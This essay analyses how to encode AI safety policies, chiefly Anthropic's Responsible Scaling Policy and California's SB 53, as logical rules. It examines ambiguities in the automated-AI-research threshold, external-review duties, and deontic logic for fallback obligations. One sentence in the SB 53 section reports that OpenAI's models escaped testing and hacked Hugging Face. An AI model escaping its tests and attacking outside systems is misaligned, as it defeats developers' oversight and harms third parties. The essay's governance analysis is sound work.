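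Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has needed this kind of question for some time. The company added the threshold to the RSP in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this level, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

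Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old levels. The threshold would now be met once Anthropic judged that a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers found this wording ambiguous because it could mean either that the pace of progress in AI capabilities doubles or that researchers' productivity does.

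A footnote in the next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), explains the first reading with numbers. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, so the gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

For the second reading, the encoder also needs to know how much faster AI improves when researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic gives no figure for this. If, for example, the rate of progress grows with the square root of research input, doubling productivity multiplies the rate by about 1.41. The yearly gain is then 9 to the power of 1.41, or about 22-fold, which is far short of 81-fold.

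Solvers handle powers badly, so it is easier to measure the rate in normal years of progress per year. A 9-fold gain is then a rate of 1 and an 81-fold gain is a rate of 2. With productivity also set to 1 in a normal year, the encoding is:

- Assumption: rate × rate = productivity
- Reading 1: rate ≥ 2
- Reading 2: productivity ≥ 2

The solver can return a productivity of 2 and a rate of about 1.41, which satisfies only the second reading. The same is true of any productivity from 2 up to just below 4. For example, a company whose AI tools tripled its researchers' output would make a gain of about 45-fold in a year, and it would have crossed the threshold under the second reading but not the first.

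This result depends on the square-root assumption. If progress were proportional to research input, the solver would return "unsatisfiable", and the ambiguity would be harmless. But the assumption may be too generous, because it applies the speedup to growth in computing power, which depends heavily on money and chips, as well as to improvement in algorithms. If computing power still grew 3-fold a year, doubled productivity would bring a gain of only about 14-fold, and an 81-fold gain would require 9 times the normal productivity.

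"Productivity" is hard to define. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and takes up half of researchers' time, even instant coding would at most double their output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions in his model. Either way, an encoder should give coding speed, research output and the pace of AI progress separate variables, since a company could report that one had doubled when the others had not.

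Anthropic chose the first reading in version 3.1. On its website, it described the update as minor, with no significant change to the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it also called the changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new threshold "involves some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent".

The changelog is right that the substance changed. The threshold in version 3.0 depended on what a model could do, measured against a fixed baseline of 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 added a test of whether Anthropic's models could replace its research staff. The other branch of its threshold compares the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose Anthropic had a model that could double the pace of progress but could not replace the whole research staff. If Anthropic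 neither used the model nor planned to, the model would meet the threshold in version 3.0 but probably not the one in version 3.1.

### The case that version 3.4 settled

The comparison in version 3.1 had a consequence that Anthropic apparently did not intend. For example, progress without AI tools might have slowed to a 3-fold gain a year, perhaps because computing power had become scarce. With AI tools, the gain would be 9-fold, matching the fastest annual gain Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much to research.

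| Version | Yearly gain that counts as double | Actual gain | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3 × 3 = 9-fold | 9-fold | Yes |
| 3.4 | 9-fold as above, and also 9 × 9 = 81-fold | 9-fold | No |

In this state AI is progressing no faster than before, yet under version 3.1 its pace counts as doubled. In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were constant or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Its reason is that the drag from other factors might keep offsetting the help from AI, which would leave progress at the same pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI improves AI at a growing pace, and says that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

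Version 3.1 might have excluded the case anyway, because it also required that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". But "could" excludes very little, and version 3.4 changed it to "seems likely to lead". Anyone encoding version 3.1 would have had to record both readings.

The new wording fits Anthropic's stated aim, but it has a drawback. In the example, AI accounts for half the pace of progress, so the company already depends heavily on AI for its research. Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats is tied to this threshold, but the reasons for keeping such logs seem to apply whether the overall pace is rising or flat.

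Version 3.4 also leaves open which period sets the "fastest" past pace. Zinner reports that in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 came from factors other than AI. If the speedup counts as progress without significant AI contributions, it raises the threshold. For example, if the normal pace was 1 and the pace during the speedup was 1.4, the threshold would rise from 2 to 2.8, and a later pace of 2.2 would no longer meet it. The requirement that a past pace last for at least three model generations might exclude the speedup, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a generation.

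The threshold also has no limit on how far ahead Anthropic may look when it "expects" a doubling. Under a literal reading, a company that was confident in 2026 that the pace would double in 2031 would already have met it. Anthropic presumably means something much nearer, and an encoder would have to ask for a date.

### A definition with mismatched types

Section 3.6 of the RSP, on external review, defines a model as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. This made sense under version 3.0, where the threshold described what a model could do. Since version 3.1, one branch of the threshold has described the pace of AI progress and the other has described "our models" as a group, so neither describes a single model.

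In a typed encoding, highlyCapable applies to a model, whereas thresholdMet applies to the company's situation on a given date. A validator like Cedar's would reject a formula that used one as the definition of the other. The encoder would then have to choose an interpretation, and there are at least three candidates:

- *Every model.* Once the threshold is met, all of Anthropic's models count as highly capable. This is simple, but it includes small and old models.
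- *Contributing models.* A model counts if its work helps to cause the doubling. This requires Anthropic to attribute the acceleration to particular models.
- *Replacement only.* A model counts only if it could replace the research staff. The pace of progress then never makes any model highly capable.

The contributing-models reading is probably closest to what Anthropic wants, because the pace matters as a sign of what its models can do. But the replacement-only reading better fits the words "it crosses the threshold". The choice affects commitments to delay development as well as external review, because the RSP's appendix on competitors uses "highly capable" in those commitments.

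### What Anthropic and METR concluded in autumn 2026

These distinctions mattered within months. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

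METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The 1.97 figure is part of why METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covers. However, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not.

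A formula that requires a factor of at least 2 treats 1.97 the same as 1.2, and the figure is too uncertain for that to be reasonable. On 5 November, alongside its review, METR published a broader study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

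The main measurement behind this used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The results vary with what METR included:

| What METR estimated | Factor |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 |

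The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 exposes another ambiguity in the RSP. The threshold refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" but doesn't specify whether this means Anthropic's models or everyone's. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

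METR's factor also isn't quite the quantity in the RSP. METR estimated improvement on well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns capabilities in aggregate. METR's baseline is a recent period in which AI may already have helped somewhat, while the RSP's baselines exclude significant help from AI. So a factor of 1.9 on METR's measure doesn't directly show whether the threshold has been reached. Even if the two quantities matched exactly, applying the threshold would still require judgement, because the RSP doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be that the pace has doubled.

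Informed readers reached different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public findings with version 3.4 and judged that the threshold had apparently already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

Anthropic's position changed over two weeks. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Zinner compared it with two later amendments. In the first, on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, but not its observations of current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current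 model as exceeding the threshold.

The documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had come out the day before. Besides judging that this model did not meet the threshold, Anthropic wrote there that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. In the variables above, the situation after 10 November looks like this:

| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 could replace the research staff | False |
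| Anthropic has observed a doubling | Not claimed |
| Anthropic expects a doubling | True |
| The threshold is met | True |

A solver would find these values consistent, because the threshold only requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. There is a good argument for allowing expectations. Zinner points out that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over, so a company that waited to observe a doubling would act too late.

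But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic kept it from publishing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. As a result, the public can't check the variable that fired the trigger.

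### Whether Anthropic must now get an external review

In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. One possible implication is an external review. Under section 3.6, Anthropic must complete a full review with at least one outside reviewer whenever a Risk Report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted. For every Risk Report *R*:

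(*R* covers a highly capable model) and significantlyRedacted(*R*) → fullyReviewed(*R*)

The August report came out before the determination, so the rule matters for the next report, which is due by February 2027. If that report covers Mythos 5.2 and similar models and Anthropic redacts it significantly, whether Anthropic must get a review depends on how the encoder repaired the definition of "highly capable".

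| Reading | Does the report cover a highly capable model? | Must Anthropic get a full review? |
|---|---|---|
| Every model | Yes | Yes |
| Contributing models | Only if Anthropic concludes that one of the models is helping to cause the doubling | Depends on that conclusion |
| Replacement only | No | No |

So if Anthropic published the report without a review, it would break its commitment under the every-model reading but not under the replacement-only reading. Unlike the square-root example, this case uses no invented figures and is close to the situation Anthropic has described.

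Anthropic's statements provide some evidence that it doesn't use the every-model reading, but they don't distinguish between the other two. It judged Mythos 5.2 individually on 9 November and declared the threshold met on 10 November. If every model counted, Mythos 5.2 would have become highly capable between those two dates. The sentence that Anthropic removed from its prospectus also treats designating a model as a separate step.

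The second condition is better defined. Under the policy, a report is significantly redacted if the redactions omit information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. The report counts as significantly redacted if any one of four parties judges that it meets this description: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

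The wording still leaves unclear what happens if the omissions do prevent outsiders from assessing the report but none of the four thinks so. The clause uses "if" where a complete definition would use "if and only if", so an encoder can't tell whether the description counts on its own. The August report shows how this could come up. An outside researcher would probably have wanted to know that Anthropic privately considered a factor above 2 plausible, but someone at Anthropic could argue that readers of the public version could still judge the overall level of risk.

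The RSP's table of thresholds could also require Anthropic to get a review. It lists the company's plans for each threshold, and for automated research these include Risk Reports subject to review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party". That entry doesn't mention highly capable models or redactions, so the determination of 10 November would seem to be enough to require a review. But the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, in this case the narrower rule in section 3.6. Separately, since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review regardless of what the models can do.

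"Fully reviewed" combines several conditions. The Trust must approve the reviewing organisation, which must have no financial interest in Anthropic. At least one reviewer must see each section of the report, with only legally necessary redactions. Except for confidential information, reviewers must be free to publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

METR's reviews of the August report meet some of these conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but a reviewer who is subject to a veto isn't free to publish, so a review on those terms would probably not satisfy section 3.6. The terms of METR's November review were closer to the policy. Anthropic could redact non-public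 information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Together, the two reviews cover only misalignment and automated research. A full review would also have to examine the analysis of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic could remove the mismatch by making the rule independent of individual models. For example, it could require a full review of any significantly redacted Risk Report published after Anthropic has determined that the automated-research threshold is met. Both conditions would then apply to a report and a date, and the three readings of "highly capable" would lead to the same result. This would add little work for reviewers, who examine the whole report anyway.

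## Writing obligations as rules and testing them for conflict

When a commitment's trigger condition is met, the company has a duty to do what it promised. Duties are hard to encode because the logic used so far has no direct equivalent of "must". With a suitable encoding, a solver can search for conflicts between duties.

### Why "must" needs more than ordinary logic

The rule on external review had the form "if the trigger fires, Anthropic gets a full review". In ordinary logic, this formula is false in any state where the trigger fires and Anthropic skips the review. A solver that takes the formula as given discards all such states, which amounts to assuming that Anthropic never breaks its promise. But a duty still holds when someone breaks it. For example, a speed limit of 60 still applies to a driver doing 80.

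The assumption is harmless for some questions. If an analyst wants to know whether a framework, if followed, would keep an unprotected model off the market, discarding the breaches is correct. But some duties apply only after a breach, and a solver that has discarded every breach can't check them.

Deontic logic, the logic of duties, separates what is the case from what ought to be. It adds an operator O, which means "it ought to be that", so O(reviewed) can be true while "reviewed" is false. Two other notions follow from it:

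- A is forbidden if O(not A) is true.
- A is permitted if O(not A) is false.

In standard deontic logic, the most studied version, O(A) is true if A holds in every ideal state, meaning a state in which everyone fulfils every duty. The logic assumes that at least one ideal state exists, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that this logic can't handle. It concerns a man who ought to help his neighbours:

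1. He ought to go.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

In English, these sentences are consistent and none of them follows from the others. The natural translation is:

1. O(goes)
2. O(goes → tells)
3. not goes → O(not tells)
4. not goes

He goes in every ideal state (line 1), so he also tells his neighbours in every ideal state (line 2), which makes O(tells) true. But lines 3 and 4 imply O(not tells). No state can satisfy both, so there is no ideal state, which contradicts the logic's basic assumption that at least one exists.

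Moving an operator removes the contradiction but makes one of the four sentences redundant. If line 3 becomes "O(not goes → not tells)", it follows from line 1, because he goes in every ideal state. If line 2 becomes "goes → O(tells)", it follows from line 4, because its condition is false.

The difficulty comes from line 3, a fallback duty (one that arises because someone has not met another duty). It concerns the best thing to do after a failure, and ideal states contain no failures.

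### A chain of fallback duties

Safety frameworks also contain fallback duties. One example is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. The policy also covered what would happen if Anthropic couldn't adopt those safeguards in time.

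| Situation | Duty for deployment | Duty for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs ASL-3 safeguards | Meet the ASL-3 deployment standard | Meet the ASL-3 security standard |
| Anthropic can't implement them immediately | Interim measures, such as blocking some responses | Interim measures, such as an isolated network |
| Interim measures can't reduce the risk enough | Withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold | Delete the weights |

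Until the security standard was in place, Anthropic would also not train any model of comparable or greater capability.

Standard deontic logic already fails on the second row. For a model that needs the safeguards, an encoder might write:

- O(safeguards)
- not safeguards → O(interim)
- not safeguards
- In every state: interim → not safeguards

The last line reflects the meaning of "interim", since Anthropic uses these measures only while the full safeguards are missing. The second and third lines give O(interim), so every ideal state has interim measures and lacks the full safeguards. But by the first line, every ideal state has the full safeguards. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a solver could then derive that Anthropic ought to publish the weights.

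Dropping the last line would make the encoding consistent, but it would also oblige Anthropic to have both the full safeguards and the stopgap, which nobody intended.

Dyadic deontic logic avoids this by attaching a condition to the duty. O(interim | not safeguards) means that interim measures ought to be in place, given that the safeguards are not. One way to interpret such a duty is to rank the possible states from best to worst. The best have the full safeguards, the next best have only interim measures, below those are states where Anthropic has withdrawn the model, and the worst have an unprotected model in use. A conditional duty holds if it is fulfilled in the best states where its condition is true. The best states without the safeguards have interim measures, so the conditional duty holds, and it doesn't contradict the duty to have the safeguards.

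An SMT solver has no built-in notion of duty, but an encoder can get most of the same benefit by recording whether each duty is in force and whether the company has fulfilled it:

- inForce₁ = needsASL3, and fulfilled₁ = safeguards
- inForce₂ = needsASL3 and not safeguards, and fulfilled₂ = interim
- inForce₃ = inForce₂ and not interim, and fulfilled₃ = withdrawn
- brokenₙ = inForceₙ and not fulfilledₙ, for each duty *n*

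If Anthropic has interim measures but not the full safeguards, broken₁ is true and broken₂ is false. The solver can represent the failure and what should follow from it without deriving a contradiction.

This encoding treats the use of interim measures as a breach that Anthropic then makes up for. The second row could instead be read as an exception, in which case a company with adequate interim measures has broken nothing. The text required interim measures to provide "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3, which suggests they were an acceptable substitute, but they applied only until the full safeguards were in place, which suggests that the original duty continued. Anthropic would do the same things under both readings, but the difference would matter under a law that penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, as California's SB 53 does.

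### A trial on the EU AI Act

In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) tested how much of this works on a real legal text. They read the Act several times to find features that ordinary logic doesn't capture, and proposed a logic for each.

| Feature | Example from the Act | Suggested logic | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | Standard deontic logic | Yes |
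| Fallback duty | A provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Dyadic deontic logic | Yes |
| Duty of a particular party | Importers must check a system before selling it | Logic of agency | Yes, with mixed results |
| Belief | A provider has "reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules | Epistemic logic | No |
| Time | A check must come before a sale | Temporal logic | No |
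| Exception | Police may use live facial recognition only for certain purposes | Non-monotonic logic | No |
| Vagueness | "to the extent to which" | Fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true | No |

The researchers encoded part of Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, and two examples of fallback duties. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, with one tool that searches for proofs and another that searches for counterexamples. The first tool proved a conclusion that should follow from the Article 5 ban. When the researchers left out some facts about the example system, the second tool correctly found a counterexample.

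The fallback duties also worked in dyadic deontic logic. In one example, a provider must make its system comply with the Act and must inform the authorities if the system doesn't comply. The tools showed that the clauses were consistent and proved that the provider of a non-compliant system had to inform the authorities. The researchers also tested whether the provider ought to kill everyone, because a hidden contradiction would make even that provable. The tool found a counterexample, so this did not follow from the clauses.

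To match Chisholm's puzzle, they made the debatable assumption that a provider whose system complies *must not* take corrective action. They acknowledge that "need not" might be a better reading, and it seems closer to what the Act means. That reading would also make the problem easier, since standard deontic logic produces no contradiction if the third sentence is only a permission.

Duties that belong to particular parties were harder to handle. The researchers first tried an existing logic of agency, but the tool couldn't find any state that satisfied the logic's basic rules, presumably because all such states are infinite. They then extended dyadic deontic logic in two ways. The simpler extension handled fallback duties, but the tool found no examples with more than two possible worlds. The more flexible extension handled fallback duties poorly, and the tool found no examples with more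 than one world.

This is partly encouraging for frameworks, because most of their duties fall on a single company, so an encoder often doesn't need a logic of agency. But Lawniczak and Benzmüller didn't test beliefs, time or exceptions, and frameworks depend heavily on all three. Fuzzy logic seems less useful. Even if everyone agreed that a risk was "significant" to degree 0.7, someone would still have to set the degree at which the company must act.

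### Exceptions

An exception makes one rule give way to another. This can mean withdrawing a conclusion after learning a new fact, which ordinary logic doesn't allow. For example, a reader who knows only that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards would conclude that Anthropic must implement them, but may have to withdraw that conclusion on learning that an exception applies. Non-monotonic logic allows such withdrawals. With an SMT solver, the encoder can instead add the condition "and no exception applies" to the rule and assume it is true unless there is a fact to the contrary.

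The encoder first has to recognise the exceptions. According to section 6.1 of version 2.2, Anthropic "may deploy or store a model" if the model is far enough below the thresholds or if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. Taken literally, this sentence forbids nothing. Most readers will understand "if" as "only if", which is presumably what Anthropic meant. On that reading, section 6.1 forbids Anthropic to deploy a model with interim measures, which section 6.2 provides for. The two sections are consistent only if the encoder treats section 6.2 as an exception, although the policy doesn't label it as one.

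A footnote contained a larger exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The encoding needs a variable for Anthropic's decision, because the other developer's behaviour alone didn't lower the safeguards.

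Some exceptions refer to future events. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. It commits a developer to repeating the full risk assessment of its most capable released models at least every six months, unless, for example, it will release a more capable model within a month. A developer that expected to meet that deadline but released the model in the third month would qualify if the exception depends on its expectation, but not if it depends on the actual release date. The template's wording, "we will place", allows both readings.

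### Beliefs and deadlines

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider must act if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system breaks the rules. Unlike a trigger that begins "if we determine", the words "reason to consider" cover a provider that had the evidence but didn't draw the obvious conclusion.

In version 2.2, Anthropic dealt with uncertainty by reversing the burden of proof. It could show that a model was below a threshold, show that it was above, or show neither. In the last case, it said it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. In an encoding, the trigger is therefore "not shownBelow" rather than "shownAbove", so a company can't avoid the duty by not finding out whether its model is above the threshold.

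Deadlines are easier, because a solver can treat dates as day numbers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, includes a duty to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them:

- reported ≤ discovered + 15

On day 10, a company that hasn't reported has neither fulfilled the duty nor broken it, so the encoding also needs a variable for today's date. The deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident, so it also depends on what the company believes. In version 2.2, Anthropic had to "act promptly" to reduce interim risk. A solver can determine that such a duty is in force, but not when it has been broken, unless someone specifies a time limit for "promptly".

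The same part of SB 53 shows how an exception can look like an additional duty. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The 15-day rule is "subject to" this provision, which leaves unclear whether a company that calls the police on the first day must still report to the Office of Emergency Services by day 15. The encoder can write down both readings, and a cautious company can satisfy either one by making both reports.

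### Defining a conflict

To search for conflicts, the encoder divides the variables into facts and choices. The facts are already settled, such as which models the company has released, what a test showed and what day it is. The choices are what the company can still do. A conflict exists if:

- for some possible facts, every set of choices makes broken₁ or broken₂ or … true

Checking a single set of facts for conflict is simple. The encoder fixes the facts and asks the solver for choices that satisfy every duty. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", those facts produce a conflict. Searching all possible facts is harder, because the solver must find some set of facts for which every choice breaks at least one duty.

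Whether a test finds a conflict depends on which of the company's actions it treats as choices. Suppose a law requires a company to publish its test results when it releases a model, and a contract requires it to keep them secret. If the company has already released the model, it can't fulfil both duties. If it hasn't, it can fulfil both by not releasing the model, so the rules limit its options but don't conflict.

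Permissions can't cause a conflict by themselves, since nobody has to use them. Under version 2.2, for example, Anthropic might have had to delete a model's weights because it couldn't protect them. The policy also said a withdrawn model "may be re-deployed" once the deployment standard could be met. Deleting the weights would have made redeployment impossible, but it wouldn't have broken a promise, because the policy only permitted redeployment.

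An analyst should also separate conflicts that can arise while a company is following its policy from those that arise only after a breach. The first kind suggests a fault in the text, but the second may be due only to the company's conduct.

Many solvers can return a set of clauses that clash, which is more helpful for fixing a long policy than the answer "unsatisfiable" alone. The most useful set is a minimal one, which becomes satisfiable if any single clause is removed. One simple method for finding a minimal set is to remove clauses one at a time and put each back only if the conflict disappears without it. A policy can contain several such sets, and each must be repaired.

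### A review schedule with no slack

Version 3.4 of the RSP is a good test because its rules for Risk Reports include several time limits. A report covers Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which must be no more than 30 days before publication. When a report goes to external reviewers, Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It also hopes that the external review will eventually be finished before the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust review the report.

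The encoding below includes two assumptions that are not in the policy.

| Name | Constraint | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | published ≤ covered + 30 | Rule in section 3.1 |
| Completeness | finished ≥ covered | Assumption: Anthropic can't finish a report on its models before the date the report describes |
| Delivery | received ≥ finished | Section 3.6.2: reviewers receive the report that goes to the Board |
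| Review time | commented = received + 30 | Request in section 3.6.2, if reviewers use all the time |
| Reviewers first | boardReviews ≥ commented | Aim in section 3.6.2 |
| Board before public | published ≥ boardReviews | Assumption: no clause requires this order |

The solver returns "satisfiable", but only one schedule is possible. Anthropic has to finish the report and send it to the reviewers on the coverage date. The reviewers comment on day 30, the Board must review the report that same day, and Anthropic must publish it before the day ends.

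Now suppose the staff need five days after the coverage date to finish the report, so that finished ≥ covered + 5. The solver returns "unsatisfiable". The minimal clashing set consists of this new constraint and every row of the table except "completeness", which the new constraint makes redundant. Relaxing any of the six would solve the problem. If reviewers had 20 days, their comments would arrive on day 25 and leave the Board five days. Allowing a coverage date 45 days before publication would give the Board ten days, but the public would get an older picture of the risks.

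Another clause causes a separate problem because it has Anthropic share the report with external reviewers within one week of submitting it to the Board and the Trust. Even if the reviewers received the report a full week before the Board did and took 30 days, their comments would not be complete until 23 days after the Board received it. Either the Board would have to wait that long to start its review, or Anthropic would have to change the one-week rule.

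None of this is a conflict in the current policy. Anthropic only says that it "will try to work toward" having the external review finished first, and "may require this later". It can also publish before the Board's review, and not every report requires external review. An encoder should make the aim of finishing external review first a soft clause, which the solver can drop if the rules leave no room for it. If Anthropic turned this aim into a rule without changing the time limits, it could create a real conflict, so a solver would be most useful before that change.

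### Conflicts between the RSP and the law

A company can also have duties under several documents, which may use the same term differently. The RSP and SB 53 both use the term "catastrophic risk". In a footnote, Anthropic defines it generally as the risk of the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it is not adopting any law's definition.

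The definition in SB 53 is much more specific. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
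- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Exclusions include information already publicly available in a similar form and lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

| Example | Catastrophic risk in the RSP? | Catastrophic risk in SB 53? |
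|---|---|---|
| A model helps a terrorist start a pandemic that kills millions | Yes | Yes |
| A model carries out a cyberattack by itself and causes $2 billion in property damage | Probably not | Yes |
| AI-written propaganda destabilises many governments over several years | Probably | Probably not, since there is no single incident of a listed type |

The RSP's and SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk each include something the other leaves out, which makes them incomparable in the terms AWS uses for access policies. An encoding therefore needs a separate predicate for each. With only one, the solver could report a contradiction between a statement that catastrophic risk is low in the RSP's sense and a finding that it is high under SB 53, although both could be true.

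The difference could also matter in court. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that reassures the public using its own definition could mislead people who have the legal one in mind. Anthropic's footnote reduces this danger for people who read it.

"Deploy" has the same problem. In SB 53 it means making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. But the RSP also refers to "internally deployed" models. SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. If the encoding had only one predicate for deployment, the solver would wrongly apply this duty as soon as Anthropic's own staff started using the model.

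### Duties to publish, follow and update a framework

SB 53 also creates duties about the framework itself. It applies most fully to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The May 2026 copy of this section in Counsel Stack (2025), a legal database, lists no amendments since enactment, but the text may change soon. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked for a stronger law, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

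The EU's Code of Practice contains similar duties for companies that sign it. The table compares SB 53 with METR's template, which follows the Code but isn't the Code's own text.

| Duty | SB 53 | METR's template |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The framework, with redactions only for listed reasons | Summaries of the framework |
| Follow | Comply with the framework, or pay up to $1 million per violation | Reassess it if changes could undermine the company's adherence to it |
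| Update | Review it at least once a year, and publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Reassess it at least once a year, and when material changes occur |

These duties differ but don't conflict. A company can satisfy both columns by publishing its whole framework, reviewing it every year and whenever something important changes, and explaining each material change within 30 days. The quality standards are also compatible, because a company can aim for the higher one and still meet the lower one. As METR quotes it, the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which means going beyond best practice. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates best practices.

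Because SB 53 requires the companies it covers to comply with their own frameworks, a company whose framework contains two clashing duties breaks the law whichever one it fulfils. It can avoid this by amending the framework before the conflict arises, but it must publish the new text and a justification if the amendment is a "material modification". The law doesn't define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. A company might regard the change as a clarification, while the state might argue that it removed a duty.

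If Anthropic used the RSP as its framework under SB 53, instead of its separate compliance document, following the RSP's own rule on amendments wouldn't be enough to comply. Anthropic publishes each new version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect, which is earlier than SB 53 would require. But it promises only to record the differences from the previous version, whereas SB 53 requires a reason for them.

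New laws will probably complicate this comparison. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that establish a state-recognised system for auditing AI. Each law may have its own definitions and deadlines, and an encoder who reuses SB 53's predicates without checking them could miss the differences.

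### Drafting errors and real dilemmas

Correcting the wording resolves some conflicts. The introduction to version 3.4 of the RSP describes Risk Reports as covering the safety of Anthropic's models "at the time of publication". Section 3.1 allows a coverage date up to 30 days earlier, and Anthropic's August report uses 15 July. Read literally, the introduction would make every such report inadequate. But according to the changelog, Anthropic added the coverage date in version 3.4, so the introduction's wording is probably left over from an earlier version. Changing it to "as of the coverage date" would remove the conflict without weakening anything Anthropic meant to promise.

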